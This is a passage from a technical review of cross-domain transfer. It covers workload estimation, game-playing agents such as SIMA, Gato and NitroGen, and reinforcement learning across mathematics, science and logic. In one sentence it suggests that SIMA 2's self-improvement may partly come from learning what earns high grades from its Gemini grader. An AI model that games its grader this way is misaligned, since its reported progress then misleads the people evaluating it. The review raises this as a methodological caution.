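| n-back | Driving | +0.245* | +0.250* | +0.009 | +0.030* |
| n-back | *Overcooked! 2* | +0.103* | +0.113* | +0.010 | −0.001 |
| n-back | *Hogwarts Legacy* | +0.011 | −0.002 | +0.005 | +0.011 |
| Driving | n-back | −0.152* | −0.167* | +0.017 | +0.009 |
| Driving | *Overcooked! 2* | −0.052 | −0.022 | +0.005 | −0.002 |
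| Driving | *Hogwarts Legacy* | −0.101* | −0.109* | −0.007 | −0.006 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | n-back | +0.040 | +0.051 | −0.004 | −0.013 |
| *Overcooked! 2* | Driving | +0.278* | +0.322* | −0.019 | −0.044* |
| *Overcooked! 2* | *Hogwarts Legacy* | −0.027 | −0.009 | −0.007 | −0.035 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | n-back | +0.044 | +0.021 | +0.014 | +0.033 |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | Driving | +0.509* | +0.513* | +0.002 | +0.037* |
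| *Hogwarts Legacy* | *Overcooked! 2* | −0.039 | +0.025 | +0.018 | +0.032 |

Quantity had no consistent effect, with an average difference of +0.004 for both network sizes. Oppelt and colleagues write that none of the differences was significant, but in their table they mark three as significant for the small network, two positive and one negative.

The effect of diversity depended almost entirely on driving. When driving was the single source, replacing some of its data with data from other domains raised the score by 0.25 to 0.51. When driving was the left-out domain, diversity lowered the score in every case. In the six pairs without driving, the average effect was only +0.02 for the base network and +0.03 for the small one.

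The largest gains may be overstated. AUROC cannot exceed 1, so a gain of 0.513 on *Hogwarts Legacy* implies that the small network trained only on driving scored below 0.49. But elsewhere in the study, Oppelt and colleagues report 0.60 for a small ConvNeXt trained on driving and tested on the same game. They average the scores of the five test groups in one analysis and pool the predictions in the other, but this difference seems unlikely to explain the gap. If 0.60 is right, the gain was nearer 0.2 than 0.5.

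The full-size network looks less impressive next to the best single source for each left-out domain. It scored lower in five of the eight comparisons (four domains and two network sizes). It was significantly worse in both driving comparisons and significantly better in one, by 0.054 on *Hogwarts Legacy* with the small network. Even that advantage is doubtful, because the two best sources for *Hogwarts Legacy* were almost tied and the advantage is no longer significant under another reasonable way of choosing between them. It also divides into +0.021 from diversity and +0.033 from quantity, neither significant on its own.

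Oppelt and colleagues conclude that diverse training protects against a source that transfers poorly but does not by itself ensure transfer to an unseen domain. This protection is useful because a developer with no data from the new domain can't tell which source will transfer poorly. The conclusion is similar to the planning results, where the best single domain often did better than eight domains together.

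The design matched the number of windows but not the number of people. The *Hogwarts Legacy* recordings come from 37 people, while the mixtures that include it draw on both groups, 83 people in all. Some of the apparent effect of diversity in the table could therefore come from having more people or a second recording setup. The quantity comparison mostly adds overlapping windows from the same people, so recruiting more people might help even though adding those windows did not.

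### Why driving was different

The base networks came fairly close to the specialists in three of the four left-out domains. The share recovered takes 0.5 as the floor.

| Left-out domain | Specialist | Full-size network, domain left out | Share recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| n-back | 0.766 | 0.713 | 80% |
| *Overcooked! 2* | 0.784 | 0.719 | 77% |
| *Hogwarts Legacy* | 0.878 | 0.786 | 76% |
| Driving | 0.879 | 0.411 | −23% |

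On driving, the network did worse than guessing. It was also badly overconfident, as the average gap between its confidence and its accuracy rose from 0.07 to 0.45. No single source task worked well either. Subtracting the published differences gives about 0.55 for the best one, the n-back.

A likely reason is that workload shows up in different signals when people drive. Specialists that received only pupil size reached an AUROC of 0.80 on the n-back and 0.79 on the two games together, but 0.64 on driving. Those that received only eye movement reached 0.83 on driving and 0.64 on the games. A network trained on the n-back and the games would therefore learn to rely on pupil size, which predicts workload much less well in driving.

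The driving and gaming groups also differed in their members, recording period and equipment. To estimate how much this mattered, Oppelt and colleagues trained networks on one group and tested them on the other. Scores on the n-back, which both groups did, fell by 0.09 to 0.22. Scores on driving fell much more. Subtracting the n-back drop left 0.35, so the change of group explains only about a fifth of the drop on driving. On the games, the same subtraction left only 0.05 to 0.12, so most of that drop came from the change of group.

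### New people and new domains

Oppelt and colleagues put all of each person's data into a single test group, so a network was never tested on anyone whose data it had trained on. This split measures transfer to new people, but it measures transfer to a new domain only if that domain is also left out of training. Confusing the two would have reversed the conclusion about driving.

A small network trained on all four domains scored 0.845 on driving, almost matching the driving specialist's 0.851. Its training data included driving data from other people, and when Oppelt and colleagues removed driving from that data, its score fell 0.48 below the specialist's. Networks trained on a single other domain averaged 0.484 on driving, and the four-domain network scored 0.36 higher because it had trained on driving, not because its training was diverse.

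*Facial Movement Dynamics Reveal Workload During Complex Multitasking* (2026) also reports separate scores for transfer to new tasks and to new people, testing the latter by leaving out each of 72 participants in turn. For new people, adding measures of task performance to one set of facial movement features raised accuracy from 43.0% to 51.0%. The pattern was different for new tasks, so a single combined score would have hidden which features help with each kind of transfer.

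### How much four domains can settle

The significance tests treat each person as a unit of evidence, so they indicate whether the results would hold for other people doing these four tasks. There are only four data points, one per task, for judging whether the results would hold for other tasks.

With the base network, the full-size model's advantage over the best single source was +0.015, −0.034, −0.021 and −0.135 in the four domains. The mean is −0.044, with a standard 95% interval from about −0.15 to +0.06, so the data are consistent with anything from a substantial loss to a modest gain. This interval is too narrow because the four networks share training data.

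Four domains are also too few to determine whether driving is unusual or whether one in four new applications would fail like this. They are also too few to establish how transfer changes as the number of training domains grows, because each left-out domain allows only a comparison between training on one domain and training on three.

Seven domains may not be enough either. *More with Less* (2026), a study of a model that answers questions about satellite and aerial images, found a correlation of 0.54 between the number of data sources in a domain and the improvement from training. The p-value was 0.24, and leaving out one domain at a time gave correlations from 0.31 to 0.83. Performance also fell in a domain with 11 sources, apparently because the model was already good at it.

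### Other comparisons at equal size

Many studies compare training on one domain with training on several without isolating the effect of diversity. *Are We Making Progress in Multimodal Domain Generalization?* reports that ordinary training on several sources beat training on one by 7.4 points on one dataset and 27.3 on another, and recommends collecting diverse sources before trying specialised methods. Unless the training sets are the same size, such gains reflect both the diversity and the quantity of the data. On the dataset with the 27.3-point gain, some single sources gave accuracies as low as 2%, so part of that gain is probably the same protection against poor sources that Oppelt and colleagues found.

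*When and How Does CLIP Enable Domain and Compositional Generalization?* compared training sets of similar size that excluded the test domain. Replacing some natural images with images in other styles raised accuracy on sketches from 19.5% to 30.1% and on clip art from 20.3% to 27.4%. Accuracy on paintings barely changed (34.1% and 33.8%). Accuracy on quick drawings rose from 0.8% to 4.8%, while networks that had trained on quick drawings of the same objects scored over 50%. Diverse training data helped more clearly here than in the workload study, but again only for some domains.

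The amount of data can matter too. *Pseudo Multi-Source Domain Generalization* (2025) compared *n* images from one domain, altered to imitate several styles, with *n*/3 images from each of three real domains. Accuracy on unseen domains rose consistently with *n* for the three real domains but not for the single altered domain, where results depended on which domain the images came from. This doesn't contradict the workload results, since new images add more information than overlapping windows from the same recordings.

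Matching the amount of training data is not enough to test transfer to an unseen domain if the training mixture includes the test domain. Jaiswal (2026), in *Geographic Diversity Beats Data Volume for Cross-Domain Generalization*, trained networks to predict how traffic scenes develop. With 63,000 scenes each, a mixture of two datasets gave 16.5% less prediction error than one dataset alone. The test scenes came from the second dataset in the mixture, so the gain could come from training on that dataset. Each network's error is also measured in its own internal representation, which makes the errors hard to compare.

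Training sets can be matched in size by different measures. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) studies language models trained on bad answers from up to four domains. It fixes the total number of tokens in those answers instead of the number of examples, because average answer length differs more than twofold between domains. It also reports results separately for each pair of domains, since an average would hide the differences between pairs.

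*Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* sets out a design that addresses the shortage of domains. It uses images of rotated and coloured digits, so new domains are easy to make. The number of training domains rises from 3 to 17, while the total number of training images and the test domain stay the same. For each number of domains, the design includes several independent random selections, so that the result does not depend on a single choice. Applying this design to workload would require recording people in many more tasks, and each session in the gaming study took two to three hours.

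## Playing video games the agent was not trained on

A network that plays a video game has to choose every key press, and each choice changes what it sees next. Researchers call such a network an agent, whether or not it contains a language model. A network that estimates workload from a recording, by contrast, only has to label what it receives.

Video games are good for testing transfer because most 3D games use the keyboard for walking and the mouse for looking around, but each has its own look, menus and rules. An agent that has learned to walk to a tree in one game could plausibly do the same in another, but it would not have learned to run mining equipment found only in the second.

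### SIMA's specialists and left-out agents

Google DeepMind's SIMA project (Scalable, Instructable, Multiworld Agent) ran nearly all the comparisons needed to test for catastrophic forgetting and for transfer to an unseen domain. *Scaling Instructable Agents Across Many Simulated Worlds* (Abi Raad, Ahuja and colleagues, 2024) describes an agent that receives the screen image and a typed instruction, such as "go to your ship", and outputs key presses and mouse movements. It learned by imitating recordings of people playing. Most instructions take less than about ten seconds to carry out.

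The researchers tested SIMA on 1,485 tasks in seven environments, each of which counts as a domain here. Three are research environments, such as Playhouse, a simulated house full of objects. The other four are commercial games, including *No Man's Sky*, in which the player explores planets by spaceship, and *Goat Simulator 3*, in which the player is a goat that causes havoc. In the research environments, software checked whether the agent had succeeded. In the games, either a program read the text on the screen or human judges who knew the game watched a video of the attempt. The judges failed any attempt in which the agent did something irrelevant first. On one set of tasks in *No Man's Sky*, experienced human players succeeded 60% of the time and SIMA 34%.

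Abi Raad and colleagues compared several kinds of agent:

- The **main agent** trained jointly on all the project's environments except two, which they kept for informal tests.
- A **specialist** for each of the seven environments trained on that environment alone.
- A **left-out agent** for each of the seven trained like the main agent, but without that environment.
- A **no-language agent** received no instructions. It provides a floor, because an agent that sees a knife, a chopping board and a carrot might cut the carrot without being told to.

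The main agent beat the specialists by 67% on average, which is positive transfer. In the planning experiments, by contrast, the shared model did worse than the specialist in all nine domains. Abi Raad and colleagues ran a permutation test in each environment to estimate how often a difference that large would arise if the two agents were equally good. The p-values ranged from 0.0002 to 0.036, and all seven stay below 0.05 after a standard correction for multiple tests.

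We can therefore be fairly confident that the main agent outperforms the specialists, but the size of its advantage is harder to interpret. The 67% is an average of relative gains, so environments where the specialist did badly can dominate it. For example, suppose one specialist succeeds 10% of the time and the main agent 20%, while in another environment the specialist succeeds 50% of the time and the main agent 55%. The relative gains are 100% and 10%, which average 55%, although the main agent is only 7.5 percentage points better on average.

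The main agent also had more data than the specialists. Oppelt and colleagues matched the amounts of data in their workload experiment, but Abi Raad and colleagues did not, so some of the gain could come from quantity instead of variety. Some may also come from overtraining the specialists. Each agent trained for 1.2 million steps, except the specialist for *Goat Simulator 3*, which had little data. Abi Raad and colleagues tested that specialist every 200,000 steps and found that it was best after 400,000. If other specialists also peaked early, the 67% is too high. They also trained each specialist only once, and a test that compares scores across tasks cannot detect an unlucky training run.

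### What carried over to a left-out game

Agents tested on a game left out of their training almost always beat the no-language agent, and in some environments they matched or beat the specialist. They could follow general navigation instructions such as "go down the hill" and pick up an object of a given colour, because colours look the same in every game and the left mouse button grabs or uses things in most of them. They did worse on skills specific to one game.

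Even when a left-out agent and a specialist had similar scores, they were usually good at different things. The specialist was better at interactions specific to the game, while the left-out agent was better at common skills it had practised in many other games. How their average scores compare therefore depends on how many of the test tasks are general ones.

Transfer was especially strong in WorldLab, a research environment built around simulated physics. Abi Raad and colleagues give three reasons. Its tasks include a larger share of general skills, such as recognising colours. It runs on the same engine as the other research environments, so the training data still included closely related environments when WorldLab was left out. And the WorldLab specialist may have been weak, because some of its training data came from older versions of the environment.

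Abi Raad and colleagues also point out a flaw in their own design. SIMA processes the screen through two pretrained image encoders, networks that turn pictures into numbers the rest of the agent can use. One had learned to match images with text, and the other to predict the next frames of a video. Before training the agents, Google DeepMind trained both encoders further on footage from some of the environments, and every left-out agent used these same encoders. A left-out agent had never practised acting in its missing game, but in some cases its encoders had already learned from footage of that game, so the game was only partly unseen. Avoiding this would have required a new pair of encoders for each left-out environment.

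*Goat Simulator 3* is the exception, because the encoders were not trained on footage from it. The left-out agent still did about as well there as the specialist, and Abi Raad and colleagues conclude that the encoders alone cannot explain the transfer. That seems right, but the evidence comes from one game, and they singled out that game's specialist for having little training data, which makes it easier to match than a specialist with plenty.

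### Gato and the Atari specialist

Two years before SIMA, DeepMind got the opposite result with Gato. Reed, Żołna and colleagues (2022), in *A Generalist Agent*, trained one network with 1.2 billion weights on 604 tasks, including old Atari video games, simulated robots, a real robot arm, image captioning and chat. Gato beat the average human on 23 Atari games, while a specialist of the same size, trained only on 51 Atari games, did so on 44. In the other seven games, the players recorded for the training data were themselves below the human average, so the specialist had little chance of beating it.

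The gap of 21 games is interference. Reed and colleagues suggest that a larger Gato would narrow it, and say they kept the network small so that it could control a robot in real time. Their other results support this, since larger versions of Gato did better than smaller ones after the same amount of training. Another possible reason for the gap is that Atari made up only about a fifth of Gato's training examples, so a specialist trained for equally long would have had about five times as much practice at Atari.

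The SIMA and Gato projects used "specialist" to mean different things, which may explain why their results differ. Each SIMA specialist learned a single environment, while the main agent also trained in other 3D worlds with the same controls. Gato's Atari specialist had already learned from 51 games, and the full Gato added mostly robots, physics simulations and text, which are of little use for learning Atari. A shared model probably gains most when each domain has little data of its own and the other domains resemble it.

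Reed and colleagues also left four tasks out of training, including Atari boxing. Gato could not take in a demonstration long enough to learn a new task from it, so instead of testing zero-shot transfer, they trained smaller versions of Gato further on a limited number of demonstrations of each task. For simulated pole-balancing and assembly tasks, pretraining on all the other data helped most. For boxing, a network that started from random weights seemed to do better than every pretrained one, including the one pretrained only on other Atari games. They suspect that boxing looks too different from the rest of the data.

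### SIMA 2 and its two left-out games

*SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025) describes the second version of SIMA, which builds on Gemini Flash-Lite, a small, fast version of Google's Gemini language model that can also process images. The agent writes its key presses and mouse movements as text and can reason in words before it acts. It trained on three research environments and seven commercial games, first by supervised learning from recordings of people, then by reinforcement learning, with rewards for succeeding at tasks. In the environments it trained on, it succeeded about twice as often as the original SIMA and came close to experienced human players.

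The SIMA Team kept two games out of training, *Minecraft* and *ASKA*, in which the player builds a Viking village. The *Minecraft* test had 50 categories of task, such as collecting coal or fighting a zombie, with 15 starting situations in each. The original SIMA completed tasks in two categories, harvesting dirt and fighting a spider, while SIMA 2 completed tasks in 26. SIMA 2's success rate was also more than 10 percentage points higher than the original's in both games.

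The figure of 26 out of 50 is the number of categories completed, not a success rate. If a category counts as completed once the agent succeeds from one of the 15 starting situations, an agent that succeeds in only 5% of its attempts would be expected to complete about 27 categories. SIMA 2's success rate must be higher than 5%, given its lead over the original, but the count does not show how much higher.

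For comparison, the SIMA Team recruited people who played video games but had never played *Minecraft* or *ASKA*, and gave them written instructions on the controls. The team counted only their first attempts, because people learn the basics of a new game within two or three tasks. These players succeeded about 19% of the time on 16 of the *Minecraft* tasks and 32% on 25 of the *ASKA* tasks. The SIMA Team suggest that the agent is approaching the level of a first-time player. They also caution against drawing strong conclusions from the comparison, since people were more likely to run out of time, while the agent tended to explore badly.

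The samples are also small. The success rates match 3 successes in 16 attempts in *Minecraft* and 8 in 25 in *ASKA*. If there was one attempt per task, the true rate could be between about 4% and 46% in *Minecraft* and between 15% and 54% in *ASKA*.

### What two left-out games cannot show

SIMA 2 had no specialists, and no separate agent for each left-out game. Without a specialist for *Minecraft* or *ASKA*, there is no way to calculate what share of a specialist's performance SIMA 2 recovered, so a low score could mean that little transferred or that the tasks are hard. Scores from first-time players are a useful reference, but they do not show what the same network could have learned from training on the game.

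The result also depends heavily on which two games the SIMA Team chose. *ASKA* resembles *Valheim*, a game in SIMA 2's training data in which players also survive in a Viking world by gathering resources, building and fighting. A full leave-one-domain-out evaluation would have included the strangest environments too, but it would have required retraining a large model ten times, which may be why nobody did it.

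A self-improvement experiment provides part of the missing point of comparison. In *ASKA*, the SIMA Team had SIMA 2 practise a fixed set of tasks, used a Gemini model to grade its attempts, and trained it on the graded attempts. At first it succeeded on fewer than a quarter of the tasks. After several rounds it succeeded on all of them, and its average score passed that of people who had played *ASKA* for hours. The same network could therefore learn far more about *ASKA* than it had carried over from other games. But Gemini graded both the practice and the final results, so some of the improvement may come from learning what earns high grades from Gemini.

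Another difficulty is that Gemini had already learned about *Minecraft*'s objects, monsters and recipes from its pretraining data, because people have written so much about the game online. Only playing it was new to SIMA 2. The SIMA Team acknowledge this, and included *Minecraft* partly to find out how far the agent could use this knowledge. CLIP had the same problem, because it had trained on millions of sketches and paintings before researchers tested it on such images. *ASKA* is a better test because it came out only in June 2024, but guides and videos for a released game can also end up in a model's training data.

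A model needs more than knowledge of a game to play it well. The SIMA Team used the ten training environments to test Gemini models that had no game training. Flash-Lite succeeded on 3.2% of tasks and the larger Gemini Pro on 7.0%, even after considerable work on the prompts. Running the same test in the left-out games, *Minecraft* and *ASKA*, would give the right baseline for the transfer test and show how much training in the ten environments contributed.

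### What SIMA 2 forgot

Training a language model to play games may make it worse at things it could already do. The SIMA Team tested for this with three benchmarks: LiveCodeBench for programming, AIME for competition mathematics, and GPQA Diamond for difficult science questions. The table shows the change in score relative to the Gemini model without game training.

| Skill | After supervised training | After added reinforcement learning |
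|---|---|---|
| Code | −4.0% | −8.4% |
| Mathematics | −25.5% | −15.4% |
| Science | −16.3% | −19.5% |

These are percentages of the original score, not percentage points. If the original model solved 60% of the mathematics problems, SIMA 2 would solve about 45% after supervised training and 51% after reinforcement learning.

The SIMA Team call the losses in mathematics and science "modest" and the overall decline minor. That is fair compared with the worst case. They cite other researchers who found that training only on actions can destroy a model's ability to hold a conversation, and SIMA 2 can still talk, reason and follow complicated instructions. But SIMA 2 lost a quarter of its mathematics score, which is a large drop by the usual standards for comparing language models.

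The loss in science is larger than it looks, because GPQA questions have four possible answers and guessing scores 25%. If the original model scored 65%, a relative fall of 19.5% would bring it to about 52%, and it would have lost almost a third of its lead over guessing.

The SIMA Team also say that reinforcement learning caused no significant further decline. The average loss over the three tests barely changed, from 15.3% to 14.4%, but the loss in code doubled, the loss in science grew, and mathematics recovered by ten points. Practice at video games seems unlikely to improve competition mathematics, so some of these changes may be noise. A single AIME exam has only 15 questions, so unless the SIMA Team combined many years of exams, a few answers could account for the recovery in mathematics.

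The losses would probably have been larger if SIMA 2 had trained on gameplay alone. The SIMA Team mixed in examples from Gemini's original pretraining data, and calls this mixture "crucial" for keeping the model's abilities. This technique, called replay, is a standard remedy for forgetting, because a change that damages an old skill also increases the training error. Training a version of SIMA 2 without the old data and scoring it on the same three tests would show how much replay reduced the losses.

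Replay also makes it harder to identify the cause of the remaining loss. Some of the loss is probably forgetting, since the model learned mathematics before it learned games. But with replay, the network must also fit old and new data with the same weights. Flash-Lite is a small model, so some of the loss could be interference between the two, which more replay would not fix.

### Agents that train on hundreds of games

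Several newer projects have trained on many more games than SIMA. *Game-TARS* (2025) describes a ByteDance agent of the same name that learned from more than 500 games and over 20,000 hours of play. ByteDance tested it on four browser games that were not in its training data and compared it with at least four people who had never played them. The agent beat the best of these people in a jumping game and a flying game, and was competitive in a racing game and an endless-running game. The test software paused the games while the agent worked out its next move, so the agent did not have to react as fast as the people did.

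ByteDance also measured how training on other games affects skill in *Minecraft*. Adding 200 billion tokens of data from other games raised the success rate from 42% to 65%. Then adding general image and text data, and recordings of agents doing other computer tasks, raised it to 72%. This is positive transfer, as with SIMA, but here too the extra data added quantity as well as variety. ByteDance had first tried training on one kind of data after another, which produced a worse agent than training on everything mixed together. The agent trained in stages may have forgotten some of what it learned early on, though ByteDance does not separate forgetting from other possible causes.

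NVIDIA's NitroGen learned from 40,000 hours of online videos of more than 1,000 games, with the players' controller inputs shown on screen. For each of two games, Magne, Awadalla and colleagues (*NitroGen*, 2026) left the game out of pretraining, trained the agent further on a limited amount of data from it, and compared the result with an agent of the same design trained only on that data. Pretraining improved the task completion rate by an average of 10% in a top-down dungeon exploration game and 25% in a 3D action role-playing game, a type that was much more common in the pretraining data.

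Magne and colleagues split the tasks in the 3D game by type and found that pretraining NitroGen improved combat by 52%, navigation by 25% and tasks specific to the game by only 5%. SIMA's agents had the same strengths and weaknesses on games left out of their training, although NitroGen had trained on far more games. NitroGen's result is not zero-shot transfer, because the agent also trained on the new game. In the abstract of the first version, Magne and colleagues wrote that NitroGen transfers effectively to unseen games, and they added "when fine-tuned" in the conference version. Lumine, another agent for 3D games, also needs further training on each new game, according to *GameWorld* (2026), which introduces a benchmark of 34 browser games.

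In *Game2Player*, a group led from the University of Illinois ran a larger test without any training on the new games (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026). They used AI agents to turn 568 browser games into test environments with 3,436 tasks. The agents found each game's internal records, such as how much iron the player has delivered, and used them to measure progress. Other agents played the games, reported faults and produced recordings for training. The group kept 50 of the games for testing and used recordings from the other 518 to train Qwen3.5-9B, an open language model with 9 billion weights that can process images.

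| Test | Before game training | After game training |
|---|---|---|
| 50 left-out games | 14.3% | 31.2% |
| GameWorld, 34 games | 30.0% | 53.1% |

The scores measure average progress towards the goal, so an agent gets partial credit for a task it doesn't finish. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (2026) notes that agents often move towards the objective without reaching it, so success rates would probably be lower than these scores.

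This design fixes two weaknesses of the SIMA 2 test. The untrained model's score is a baseline that already reflects whatever Qwen learned about games in pretraining, and the test uses 50 games instead of two. Even if the improvement varied from game to game with a standard deviation of 30 points, the standard error would be about 4 points, well below the measured gain of 17. The tests include no specialists for comparison, so they still do not show how much of the possible improvement the model achieved.

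Some of the gain may come from learning the test format. The same system built the training games and the 50 test games, so the model received instructions, controls and screenshots in the same way in both. GameWorld is a partial check, since other researchers built it and its games do not overlap with the training games. The gain was even larger there, at 23 points, but Jiang and colleagues also ran those games through their own software. Simple browser games also tend to be similar, so some of the 50 test games may closely resemble games among the 518 used for training.

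In a smaller experiment, *Odysseus* (2026) trained an agent by reinforcement learning on five levels of *Super Mario Land*, then tested it in increasingly unfamiliar settings: new situations in those levels, the game's five remaining levels, and all 32 levels of a different game, *Super Mario Bros.* It reports signs of transfer to both the new levels and the new game. The two games belong to the same series, so this is a much smaller step than from *Valheim* to *Minecraft*.

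General models with no special training in games have meanwhile improved a lot. In *From Game Generation to Game Playing* (2026), Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview scored 0.473 on average across five games, and GPT-5.5 scored 0.463. Open-P2P, an agent trained on more than 8,300 hours of human play, scored 0.037 on the same games. These results are hard to compare with the 7.0% that Gemini Pro scored in the SIMA 2 study, because the games and the test software differ. But they suggest that an agent built on a recent language model may do fairly well in a new game before it has trained on any game, which makes it more important to measure the agent's score before that training.

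It is becoming difficult to find games that such models know nothing about. *PlaySuite* (2026) tests models on 5,734 open-source games without any further training, but cannot rule out that the games, their source code or descriptions of them were in the models' training data. According to the paper, adding newly released games would reduce this problem but not eliminate it.

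## Learning mathematics, science, logic and puzzles by reinforcement learning

A language model's pretraining data often includes text about the games it later plays, and it includes far more about mathematics and science. If the model gets better at mathematics after training on logic puzzles, it may have learned something new from the puzzles, or the training may only have made it use what it had already learned in pretraining.

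Many experiments on this question use reinforcement learning on problems whose answers a program can check. The model writes several attempts at a problem, and a program marks each final answer right or wrong. Training then makes the right attempts more likely and the wrong ones less likely. This is on-policy training, because the model learns from its own outputs rather than from solutions others wrote.

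A widely used algorithm, GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), grades each attempt against the model's other attempts at the same problem:

$$A_i=\frac{r_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Here $r_i$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the rewards in the group. If the model gets two of eight attempts right, the mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.43, so each right attempt scores +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. If all eight are wrong or all eight are right, the rewards are equal and the model learns nothing from that problem. GRPO therefore relies on problems that the model already solves some of the time, so it is well suited to strengthening existing skills.

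### Training on one domain and testing on four

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *When Domains Interact*, trained Qwen3-4B-Base, an open language model from Alibaba with 4 billion weights. It is a base model, which means that it has learned to predict text but has had no training in following instructions. They took 5,000 training problems from each of four domains:

- **Mathematics**, with MATH500, a set of 500 competition problems, as the test.
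- **Science**, in the form of multiple-choice questions, with GPQA as the test.
- **Logic**, in the form of knights-and-knaves puzzles. Each character either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver has to work out which is which.
- **Puzzles** of 36 other kinds.

They trained one model on each of four domains and tested each model on all four. The published settings list a single random seed and six passes through the data, whereas the text of the paper gives 15 passes.

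The study contains two sets of scores that cannot be compared with each other. The training software logged accuracy at every step, and Yang and colleagues later evaluated the finished models separately. The mathematics specialist scored 66.3% on MATH500 in the logs and 82.8% in the final evaluation. The logic specialist scored 97.7% in the logs and 88.1% in the final evaluation. Yang and colleagues do not explain the difference. Only the logs include scores from the start of training, so each model's gain can be calculated only from them.

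This table shows the logged scores. The starting scores vary a little between runs.

| Tested on | Start of training | After mathematics | After science | After logic | After puzzles |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics (MATH500) | 36–42% | 66.3% | 62.6% | 60.6% | 58.4% |
| Science (GPQA) | 8–11% | 19.6% | 36.9% | 21.5% | 29.2% |
| Logic | 20–22% | 30.3% | 25.9% | 97.7% | 32.9% |
| Puzzles | 2–3% | 5.9% | 3.9% | 6.2% | 29.0% |

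Mathematics scores rose by 18 to 26 points whichever domain the model trained on. Measured from the average starting score, the models trained on science, logic and puzzles gained 86%, 79% and 70% as much as the model trained on mathematics. Training on other domains helped much less with logic. The model trained on logic reached 98%, while the other three finished between 26% and 33%, with 6% to 15% of its gain. The results for puzzles were almost the same.

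The three models trained without science gained 9 to 19 points on GPQA, which seems intermediate compared with the other domains, but the gains from training on mathematics or logic are not evidence of any improvement in science. Guessing scores 25% on GPQA, and the model started at about 10%, so it must often have failed to give an answer that the program could read. After training on mathematics or logic, it still scored below 25%. A model that had learned only to finish with one of the four answer letters would have done better. Only the model trained on puzzles passed 25%, by four points.

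### Why the order of training matters

Yang and colleagues next trained models on two domains in sequence and scored them in the final evaluation.

| Training | Mathematics | Science |
|---|---|---|
| That domain only | 82.8% | 38.3% |
| Mathematics, then science | 83.3% | 40.8% |
| Science, then mathematics | 77.8% | 25.4% |

The model that trained on mathematics first kept its mathematics and did slightly better in science than the specialist. The model that trained on science first lost 12.9 points in science when it went on to mathematics, a case of catastrophic forgetting that took it back to the level of guessing. It also finished five points behind the specialist in mathematics. Because it had trained on mathematics last, this shortfall is entrenchment rather than forgetting. Training on a mixture of the two domains worked better than starting with science but not as well as starting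 with mathematics.

In nine of the twelve sequences, the score on the first domain fell by about two points or less after training on the second, and in some it rose slightly. The exceptions were science followed by mathematics (−12.9), logic followed by science (−5.1) and mathematics followed by puzzles (−4.0). The generally small losses fit a finding in *RL's Razor* (2025) that reinforcement learning leaves old skills nearly intact, perhaps because on-policy training changes a model's behaviour less than training on other people's answers.

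A single seed is weak evidence for each of these numbers, but the effect of putting mathematics before science appeared again in longer sequences. Yang and colleagues ran all six orders of mathematics, science and logic, and all six of mathematics, science and puzzles. The final science score was 36% to 39% in the six runs where mathematics came before science, and 26% to 32% in the six where it came after. Mathematics also scored higher in every run where it came before science. Such a clean split is unlikely to be due to chance, even if some of the runs shared their early stages.

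Nobody knows why the order matters so much. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of pretraining, overlapping knowledge and the training process. One possibility is that multiple-choice questions reward bad reasoning. If a model reasons badly and then picks one of four options at random, it will be right a quarter of the time, and GRPO will then strengthen the bad reasoning. A model that has already learned to reason well in mathematics might do this less often. Repeating the experiment with science questions that require a written answer could test this explanation.

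*Advancing General-Purpose Reasoning Models with Modular Gradient Surgery* (2026) reports both problems in a different pair of domains, general chat and mathematics. Reinforcement learning on the second domain reduced performance on the first, and training on the first limited what the model could learn in the second, which the paper calls rigidity. The order mattered here too, as later chat training harmed mathematics less than later mathematics training harmed chat.

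### Mixing the domains or training in sequence

This table compares four ways of covering mathematics, science and logic, again with scores from the final evaluation. The two sequences shown are the best and the worst of the six.

| Training | Mathematics | Science | Logic | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three specialists | 82.8% | 38.3% | 88.1% | 69.7% |
| Logic, then mathematics, then science | 84.0% | 36.7% | 87.3% | 70.0% |
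| Science, then mathematics, then logic | 78.2% | 27.0% | 63.8% | 56.3% |
| All three mixed | 80.4% | 40.0% | 95.4% | 71.9% |

Joint training had the highest average, and did so again when puzzles replaced logic. Compared with the specialists, the joint model scored 2.3 points lower in mathematics (interference) and 7.2 points higher in logic (positive transfer). It trained on 15,000 problems and each specialist on 5,000, so some of the gain in logic may come from extra practice at reasoning of any kind.

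The best sequence beat the specialists by only 0.3 points, which is too little to show that a good order is better than separate models, and Yang and colleagues identified it after seeing the test scores of all six. The worst sequence scored 13.4 points below the specialists, mostly for reasons other than forgetting. Its largest gap was in logic, the domain it trained on last, where it scored 24 points below the specialist. A model trained on science and then mathematics scored 77.8% in mathematics and 25.4% in science, and further training on logic lowered neither score. About 3.8 of the 13.4 points therefore come from forgetting science, and the other 9.6 come from learning mathematics and logic less well than the specialists did.

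A likely reason for the poor result in logic is that reinforcement learning makes a model's attempts more alike. Cheng, Hao and colleagues (2025) found in *Revisiting Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning from A Cross-Domain Perspective* that the variety of a model's outputs collapsed during training. GRPO needs some attempts to succeed where others fail, so a model that always approaches a new kind of problem in the same wrong way will learn it slowly. Yang and colleagues did not measure how much the attempts varied, but logging how often all eight got the same reward would be an easy check.

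*Omni-Thinker* (2025) proposes choosing a good training order without trying them all, by measuring how much training on each domain changes accuracy in every other domain. It assumes that training on a later domain always multiplies an earlier domain's accuracy by the same factor, and that a model fully trained on a domain always reaches the same score there. The paper describes this as a toy approximation.

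Yang and colleagues' results give some idea of how well such a rule works. Mathematics training left science with 66% of its accuracy and logic training left it with 98%, so the rule predicts a science score of 25% in the worst sequence, close to the actual 27%. For logic, the rule predicts 88%, the specialist's score, but the model scored only 64%. The rule predicts forgetting fairly well but does not account for entrenchment, which caused most of the loss.

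### The same pattern in six domains

Cheng and colleagues ran a similar study in six domains: mathematics, code, science, logic, questions about tables, and simulation, in which the model predicts the output of a program without running it. They trained Qwen2.5 base models with 7 and 32 billion weights on 3,000 problems from each domain.

Mathematics, code and science improved substantially when the models trained on other domains, while logic, simulation and tables improved little unless the models trained on them directly. The patterns were very similar for both model sizes. The models trained on all six domains did about as well as the specialist models, and sometimes better, so the domains interfered little with one another.

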